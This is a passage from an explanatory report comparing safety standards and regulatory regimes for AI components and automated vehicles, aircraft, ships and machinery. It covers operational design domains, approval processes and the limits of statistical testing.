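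At level A1, the maker must therefore detect the drift, retrain the network offline, verify it again and install it as an update. Installation needs its own precautions, such as updating a truck only when it is parked and checking that the new version has loaded completely. In a warehouse, the maker might go through this process once a year, when the operator changes something. On public roads, where changes come without notice, the maker may be retraining and verifying almost continuously. The rule against learning in operation still makes sense there, because a person decides when a new version is ready, but it makes an open environment more expensive.

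### Where automation and environment come in

The scheme has no row or column for the level of automation or the openness of the environment. A note lists both among the factors "of high relevance" to the classification, and clauses 8.2 and 8.4 discuss them, but no rule converts either into a usage level or a technology class. For example, "full automation" in clause 8.2's table of heteronomous and autonomous systems does not imply usage level A1.

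Their influence is indirect. Higher automation can remove a person whom the safety argument relied on, and if an AI component takes over that person's protective role, its usage level rises. Removing the attendant from the airport shuttle leaves the obstacle detector at A1. But a program that used to suggest when the attendant should close the doors may now close them itself, which would move it from C to A1.

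The environment mainly affects the class. The same pedestrian network might be in Class II in the warehouse, where engineers can show that their tests cover the described conditions, and in Class III in the public yard, where they cannot. Two assessors could disagree about the yard, since the report gives no test for when an environment is too complex. This flexibility is understandable in a document for every industry, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the people who use the scheme.

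### An informative report and its planned successor

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides guidance and no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. The report describes its scheme as "an example", and describes the list of usage levels and the table that combines them with the classes in the same way. Flehmig and colleagues write that their design is "in compliance with" the report. Strictly, a design can only follow the report's advice, because it has no requirements to comply with, and a certificate of conformity to a usage level would have little meaning.

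ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, is due to provide requirements. It began as one document and now has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to BSI's page on the third part. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* lists the project for the requirements as registered on 6 May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

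According to DIN's entry for the project, the scope of Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The specification is to set requirements for each use on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. A maker might then have to carry out steps that TR 5469 only describes, such as choosing acceptance criteria for each stage of an AI system's work. The scope does not mention usage levels or technology classes, so it is unclear whether they will become binding.

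Engineers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. IEC 61508 or its counterpart in a particular industry would therefore still determine how reliable a safety function has to be, while TS 22440 would cover the AI used to build or support it. This seems sensible, because a worker struck by a forklift suffers the same harm whether the faulty component was AI or conventional. This arrangement also means that the new specification will depend on stated conditions, as the older standards do, unless its own requirements address environments that nobody can describe fully.

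### Two documents for road vehicles

The car industry already has more specific documents. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. According to ISO's abstract of the draft, it covers malfunctions and insufficient performance of AI in road vehicles, from the first safety requirements to use on the road. It drew on TR 5469, according to BSI's page for the original TS 22440 proposal.

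*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and applies it to a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. In this case study, engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole function and divide it among the function's parts, including the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet its share, the engineers have to revise the design around it, so the process can take several rounds.

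The requirements for the AI system also depend on a definition of its input space, the range of inputs it has to handle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a module that detects whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers might require the module to recognise the edge of the permitted area even when tall buildings disturb the satellite signal. To test this, they would have to specify how strong the disturbance can be. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore brings the environment into the requirements early, whereas in TR 5469 it is one of several factors behind a classification. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers also derive new requirements from insufficiencies found in operation.

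*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) gives the full title of ISO/TS 5083 as "Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems — Design, verification and validation". The standard thus concerns the automated driving system as a whole, of which AI may be only a part, while ISO/PAS 8800 concerns AI in any road vehicle, including one that a human drives. Egawa and Mariani list an annex on the safety and cybersecurity of AI in the 2022 draft of ISO/TS 5083. The maker of a robotaxi could use ISO/TS 5083 for the driving system and ISO/PAS 8800 for the pedestrian detector inside it.

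Another standard may add numerical failure limits. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the Chinese broadcaster CRI, describes a new international project led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says that automated driving may have at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this limit among the AI subsystems. With four subsystems and equal shares, each could fail at most once in 40,000 hours. Each subsystem would have to run for about 120,000 hours without a failure to show this at 95% confidence, according to the bound for failure-free testing.

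How strict the target is depends on what counts as a failure. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles, roughly how far human drivers travel between injury crashes in Waymo's comparison. One injury crash in that distance would be no improvement on human driving, but one brief loss of a camera image might be excellent. The new standard will need to define failure as carefully as it sets the number of hours.

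### Starting from the environment

Two other approaches give the environment more prominence. One is VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule on the development and trustworthiness of "autonomous/cognitive systems", which again uses "autonomous" more loosely than ISO/IEC does. VDE wrote it for open environments. It is not limited to one industry, so a maker of delivery robots could use it where the road-vehicle documents do not apply.

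TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, ties each certificate to a defined application domain in its 2025 audit scheme. A certificate for the forklift's pedestrian network might cover adults in high-visibility vests in artificially lit warehouses. It would not show that the network works for children in the public yard, even if the network and the truck were identical. Tying the certificate to a domain avoids the mistake behind phrases such as "SIL 3 controller". It also gives the warehouse operator a clear reason to call the certifier before admitting visitors.

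However, the domain definition can have the same gaps as an ODD. For example, "artificially lit warehouses" includes a warehouse with mirrors leaning against a rack, even though the auditors may never have seen the network tested with reflections.

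## What regulators require at each level and in each domain

A certificate for one domain protects people only if someone can stop the owner from using the machine in another. A certification company can withdraw its certificate, but only a public authority can keep the machine out of service. Authorities differ in which systems they cover, what the maker must prove, who examines the proof, and what happens when the maker wants to widen the domain.

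### Lane keeping on a motorway

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping at SAE Level 3. Under its type-approval system, a national authority examines each new type of car before the maker sells it, usually with the help of a technical service that runs the tests. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the result.

A separate UN regulation, published in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, covers driver assistance at Level 2 and distinguishes it from automated driving. Both kinds of system steer and control the speed continuously, but only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because it can manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within its operational design domain (ODD). The word "reasonably" limits what the maker has to prove. A maker can reasonably expect a mattress on a motorway, but perhaps not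 a lorry carrying traffic lights if nobody has reported one before.

Regulation 157 itself sets much of the ODD. The feature may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its maximum speed was originally 60 kilometres per hour, but an amendment raised this to 130 from January 2023 and allowed automatic lane changes. A manufacturer could not get approval under this regulation for use on city streets, however good its evidence, until governments had amended it again.

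Because the domain is narrow, the drafters could express some of the required behaviour as a formula. Suppose a slower car cuts in, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

Here 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is the time allowed for the brakes to reach full force. If the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and the other at 40, v is about 5.6 metres per second and the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. A technical service can stage this on a test track, and observers will agree on whether the car passed.

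The rules for the human are harder to test. The car must check that the driver is available, for example by monitoring eye and head movements. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. In some of the conditions that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues reviewed, even an average driver would need more than ten seconds. For such cases, the regulation requires the car to stop by itself if nobody responds.

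### Two UN rules for automated driving in general

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two much broader sets of rules. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation, which other countries, such as the United States, can also adopt. Both contain the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

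Neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation had changed what a maker must do by the autumn of 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but this was wrong for Regulation 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has effect only where a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each participating country is expected to start this process, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't adopt the text.

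Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle-regulation tracking site. The maker describes the operational design domain (ODD), as the regulation sets no single list of permitted roads. The description must cover geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global text. The maker then submits a safety case arguing that the remaining risk within the ODD is not "unreasonable".

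The text also contains requirements for behaviour that are much less precise than the formula for cutting in. Sidley quotes one requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Suppose a car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the van behind runs into it. One assessor might blame the car for braking without a good reason, and another might blame the van for following too closely. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the car had met the requirement.

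Nobody can write a complete set of formulas for motorways, city streets and car parks, so drafters who wanted one regulation for all three had little choice but to move much of the burden to the maker's organisation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at the forum's March session that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The safety management system is how a company organises its safety work, from development until the last vehicle is off the road, and auditors check it. The authority can also ask for demonstrations and additional tests. The authority needs much more expertise for this work than for measuring a braking distance.

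Automated cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this driver as a general point of comparison. A maker could compare the car with a model of a human driver or assess its behaviour directly, and neither method would count as better. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method works best, but it means two makers could meet the same legal standard by quite different measures. The guidance was still under revision in September 2026.

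According to AUTOCRYPT, the global text distinguishes levels of automation mainly by whether a feature needs a fallback user. A feature that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". J3016 leaves the fallback at Level 3 to the human and treats a system's own emergency stop as optional. The law requires that stop, so a manufacturer that met only J3016's definition of Level 3 would not get approval.

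China's requirements are more detailed. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers Levels 3 and 4 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. If a Level 3 user fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes as part of its minimal risk manoeuvre.

The first version of the UN rules doesn't cover remote assistance or provide a common classification for describing an ODD, both of which are on a list of future work in GlobalAutoRegs. Remote assistance played a part in both the Austin school bus incident and the congestion in San Francisco. A careful maker would cover such problems in the safety case anyway, but an authority has no specific rule to enforce if a maker doesn't. Without a common classification, two makers may describe the same road so differently that an authority can't easily compare their claims.

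To widen the operational design domain (ODD) under Regulation 185, the maker would revise the safety case and apply to the authority for an extension of the approval. Mutual recognition complicates this. When Switzerland asked about the powers of approval authorities under one paragraph of the draft, the British representative replied that the paragraph covered only the authority granting an approval, not those receiving it. A country with long, icy winters may therefore depend on the judgement of an authority with no experience of ice. A car approved only for dry roads should not drive itself on ice, but this restriction gives some protection only if the first authority checked that the car recognises ice.

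### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has had its own type approval for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers the automated driving systems of "fully automated vehicles". The details here come from the original text, which the Commission has since amended. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The original regulation covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, travelling between hubs on a predefined route, and self-parking in a predefined car park. The airport shuttle would fit the second. A privately owned car that drives itself anywhere would fit none of them, so here too the law limited the operating domain before any manufacturer described one.

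This regulation also suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication of what might be acceptable, and allows the maker to justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the suggested rate is a little over a third of that. By the bound for failure-free testing, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate the suggested rate at 95% confidence. Waymo's 271 million miles would take about 11 million hours at the same speed. No maker could collect this evidence before entering the market, so the rate can only serve as a target for the safety case.

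Type approval alone does not allow a vehicle to carry passengers in a particular town, because member states keep their powers over traffic and local transport services. An operator who wants to run the shuttle on a new route may therefore need both an extension of the type approval and local permission. *Type Approval for ADS* (2026) warns that gaps between the different sets of rules could stop vehicles from entering service.

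In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as driving itself only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car is therefore outside the scheme, however well it drives, because its driver must monitor it. To qualify, a vehicle must also be able to travel safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

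The Act then distinguishes two kinds of journey. The first has a "user-in-charge" in the vehicle, who doesn't have to drive while the feature is on but must take over when the feature signals them to. This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. The second has no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Removing the attendant from the shuttle would therefore add a second organisation with legal duties, alongside the company responsible for the driving system. This arrangement suits the work of remote assistants better than a single automation level from 0 to 5, because somebody has to employ, train and supervise them.

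The safety principles under the Act must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The authorisation states where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw it. A maker who wants to add night driving has to ask for a variation. The government planned to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit for passenger services available earlier.

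### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley contrasts these standards with the UN text, which lets makers justify their own approach. Objective standards work well for headlamps and brakes but badly for robotaxis, because the regulator can't write an objective test for conditions that nobody has described.

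US federal vehicle safety standards contain no general requirement for automated driving. A manufacturer can widen a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) without federal permission as long as the vehicle still meets the standards. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption because of its equipment, regardless of how well it drives itself.

NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong. It can investigate a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety and order a recall, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded lanes followed this process. The agency can examine how the cars behave on the road, including behavior that no safety case anticipated, but children had to cross in front of cars with the school bus fault before anyone found it. Type approval might not have found it either, since a software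 update introduced the fault, but an authority could at least have asked the company how it tested updates before releasing them.

American rules may change somewhat. On 31 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and dealings with emergency services. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand the agency's powers and replace many of the states' separate rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

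For now, the states make most of the decisions about where a robotaxi may drive. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The company must describe the ODD and get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles before extending a deployment beyond it. A second state agency decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

### Aircraft: guidance for levels 1 and 2

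The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance for AI at EASA's levels 1 and 2, where the system assists people or works with them. The amount of evidence an applicant needs depends on the AI level and on how severe a failure could be.

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested is at level 1 if it only assists the pilot by displaying the runway's position. The applicant must define the conditions in which the detector works, show that the training data cover them, measure its performance on unseen data, and provide in-flight monitoring of whether the conditions still hold. The applicant must also show that pilots can understand the output well enough to use it. If the detector's software flies part of the approach under the pilot's direction, it is at level 2. The applicant must then also show that the pilot knows how tasks are divided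 with the system, that the system provides explanations at the right moment, and that the pilot can take the task back.

EASA has deferred level 3. Its November 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the guidance into detailed specifications and accepted ways of meeting them, again for levels 1 and 2. Extending the same requirements to level 3 would be hard because many of them concern what the human sees, understands and can correct, and at level 3B no human can overrule the system. An applicant would have to replace that evidence with evidence about the machine, as a forklift maker does after removing the driver.

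The guidance also excludes learning in operation. It covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval. If the applicant retrains the model later, that changes an approved product and needs its own approval. Widening the domain does too. If an airline wants to use a daylight runway detector at night, somebody has to produce and examine new evidence about night landings. This process is slow, but most airports also change more slowly than city streets.

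### Ships and their operating envelope

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is introducing its code for autonomous ships in two steps. Under the roadmap its safety committee agreed in 2025, governments were to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, gain experience with it, and then adopt a mandatory code that would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, existing treaties govern a ship without a crew, and the flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, decides how the owner can satisfy rules written for ships with people on board.

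The drafts rely more on a description of each ship's operation than on the IMO's four degrees. The owner sets out an "operational envelope", which covers the conditions in which the ship may operate, as an ODD does, and also whether people or machines are in control in each of them. A cargo ship's envelope might allow the software to steer in open water with light traffic but require a person ashore to take control in a strait. The owner must also define fallback states for when the ship leaves its envelope or loses an essential function.

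Stopping may not help at sea, because a ship without power drifts and can anchor only in shallow water. The owner of a coastal ferry could perhaps show that a tug would reach it within an hour. If the owner then wanted to run the ferry across an ocean, the flag state would have to consider a fallback lasting days, even though traffic there is lighter and the software's everyday task is easier. The drafts also keep a human master responsible for every ship, wherever that person works.

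### Machines that go on learning

From 20 January 2027, Regulation 2023/1230 will govern machinery in the European Union, including presses, robots and forklifts. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but for some categories an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must take part. One of these categories is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A machine with such a system built in also needs outside assessment, but only for that system.

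Self-evolving behaviour is different from autonomy in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989, as three versions of the forklift show.

| Forklift | ISO/IEC 22989 | Outside assessment because of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in operation to brake earlier on a damp floor | Heteronomous | Yes |
| Uses a conventional stopping function, but its route planner can decide to start working in the public yard | Autonomous | No, because the planner performs no safety function |
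| Stops for people with a network that its maker trained and then froze | Heteronomous | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |

The last row could affect many makers, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". One could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, so the maker may assess it alone. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. But the term could also cover a frozen network, because its behaviour evolved during training instead of coming from a programmer. This wider reading fits the purpose better, because behaviour that nobody specified is hard to check whether or not the network goes on learning.

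The regulation applies to the second forklift. Under its essential safety requirements, control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic, designed for varying levels of autonomy, must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The task and movement space closely match the goal and operating domain in ISO/IEC's definition. The regulation therefore allows a machine to learn, subject to assessment, but requires it to stay heteronomous. For these machines, it in effect gives legal force to Burton and McDermid's advice against systems that adapt their own goals. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is stricter about learning, since it advises against any learning during operation by components that can affect a safety function.

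The regulation also distinguishes closed from open environments, though it doesn't use those terms. A driverless mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. A forklift that works among staff therefore needs detection devices. If a warehouse owner later removes the fence around an enclosed forklift and this creates a new hazard that the maker did not plan for, the change may count as a "substantial modification". If it does, the owner takes on the maker's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment.

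### What each regime depends on

The following table compares the regimes by the features that chiefly determine the maker's duties.

| Regime | Duties depend mainly on | Who checks | To widen the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level and domain: Level 3, on the roads and at the speeds in the text | Approval authority and technical service | Governments amend the regulation if the new conditions are outside it |
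| UN Regulation 185 | Level and domain: an automated driving system in the maker's own ODD | Approval authority | The maker revises the safety case and applies for an extension |
| EU 2022/1426 | Level and domain: fully automated vehicles in listed uses | Approval authority, with local permission for the service | The maker applies for an extension, and the operator may need new local permission |
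| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Level and domain: whether a user is in charge, and where | The government | The government varies the authorisation |
| US federal law | Consequence: a defect that creates an unreasonable risk | The maker, then NHTSA if a problem appears | No federal approval |
| California | Level and domain: with or without a driver, in a stated ODD | State agencies | The company applies for an amended permit |
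| EASA guidance | Level and consequence, for models that no longer learn | EASA | The applicant needs approval for the change |
| IMO draft code | Domain: the operational envelope | Flag state | The flag state examines the new envelope |
| EU 2023/1230 | Learning, and whether the working zone is enclosed | The maker, or a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's duties |

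### Approving one use in one context at a time

Nearly all of these regimes treat a wider domain as a new application, for which the maker needs evidence from conditions where the system has not yet been allowed to operate. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose making the gradual collection of this evidence part of certification. Under their "dynamic certification", a certificate lists permitted pairs of use and context, and the regulator and the maker revise the list as they learn more.

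The process begins with a model of the system that specifies its modules, the contexts where it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the environment that it should withstand. Testing then has three stages. Early-phase testing uses a laboratory or a simulation. In transitional testing, the system operates under close control in a realistic setting, such as an industrial park with little public traffic, and the testers deliberately look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system enters real use within the permitted pairs of context and behaviour, under supervision that the regulator can reduce over time. The system can return to an earlier stage if it behaves unexpectedly.

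In the delivery drone example, p₁ is the probability that the drone loses its connection and has to land, and p₂ is the probability that it regains the connection. At first the designer knows neither and assumes they are equal. A program then calculates the drone's best strategy. With that strategy, the drone delivers its parcel without landing on the ground robot at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designer reruns the model with separate values. The result might be a condition for approval, such as a p₁ of no more than 0.15.

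Suppose the drone meets this condition in the suburb but not in the city. The regulator could approve suburban deliveries immediately. For the city, the designer could fit a better radio, which changes the system, or the city could put up more signal towers, which changes the context. Landing only on roofs would change the use. The drone would then succeed for any values of p₁ and p₂, although it might wait on a roof for a very long time.

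A real regulator would hardly accept a success rate of 93%, since up to seven deliveries in a hundred could end in a crash or never arrive. The example still shows why pairs are useful. A single approval decision for the drone would either keep it out of the suburb, where it may be acceptable, or let it into the city, where it isn't yet acceptable.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their method with the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, first for limited uses under careful supervision and then more widely. California's permits are a closer parallel. Permission to test without a driver in certain districts, below a certain speed, is in effect a permitted pair, and the state can suspend it, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits. But the state was reacting to a serious crash, whereas in dynamic certification testers would have searched for such failures in the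 middle stage, and might have tested what the car does after another vehicle throws somebody into its path. The proposal also involves the regulator in early design decisions, while a permit agency normally judges a finished vehicle. That could prevent expensive mistakes, though a regulator who helped choose a design may later find it awkward to reject it.

The main objection to supervised testing on public roads is that members of the public bear the risk while the manufacturer learns. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to take part and may benefit from the drug, Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in any test when a test car with a human operator hit her in Tempe.

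Starting with a small fleet limits both the harm and how much anyone learns. Suppose 50 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 180 days, or 900,000 miles in all. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, they would have about 3.4 crashes with injuries. If the cars were twice as dangerous, they would have about 6.8. That is about 3.4 additional crashes, compared with 68 if the company had started with 1,000 cars. However, the more dangerous fleet would have a 9% chance of having three crashes or fewer, and so of looking no worse than human drivers.

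In 2025, California proposed that companies test self-driving cars for at least 50,000 miles before moving from one permit to the next. A car with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would still have about a 15% chance of driving that far without one. Testing over that distance can expose clumsy behaviour and frequent faults, but it can't establish that the car is as safe as a human driver.

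The objection is not decisive, because the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a human driver, who also imposes a risk on pedestrians without asking them. If the new system is safer, delay prolongs the greater risk. This reply works only where earlier evidence gives good reason to think that the next stage will be no more dangerous than the traffic it replaces. It would have justified Waymo's move to a further city with similar streets and weather more easily than Uber's tests in Tempe, where the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

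A regulator can also have companies do much of their testing away from people who never agreed to take part. Testers can use a dummy on a closed track to simulate a fallen pedestrian, and staff in an industrial park can at least be told that a trial is under way. For the remaining tests, the permit could set in advance how many crashes, missed signals or failed fallbacks would return the fleet to the previous stage. Otherwise, the company and the regulator will have to decide after the failures occur, when the company has already spent its money and has a strong incentive to attribute the crashes to bad luck.
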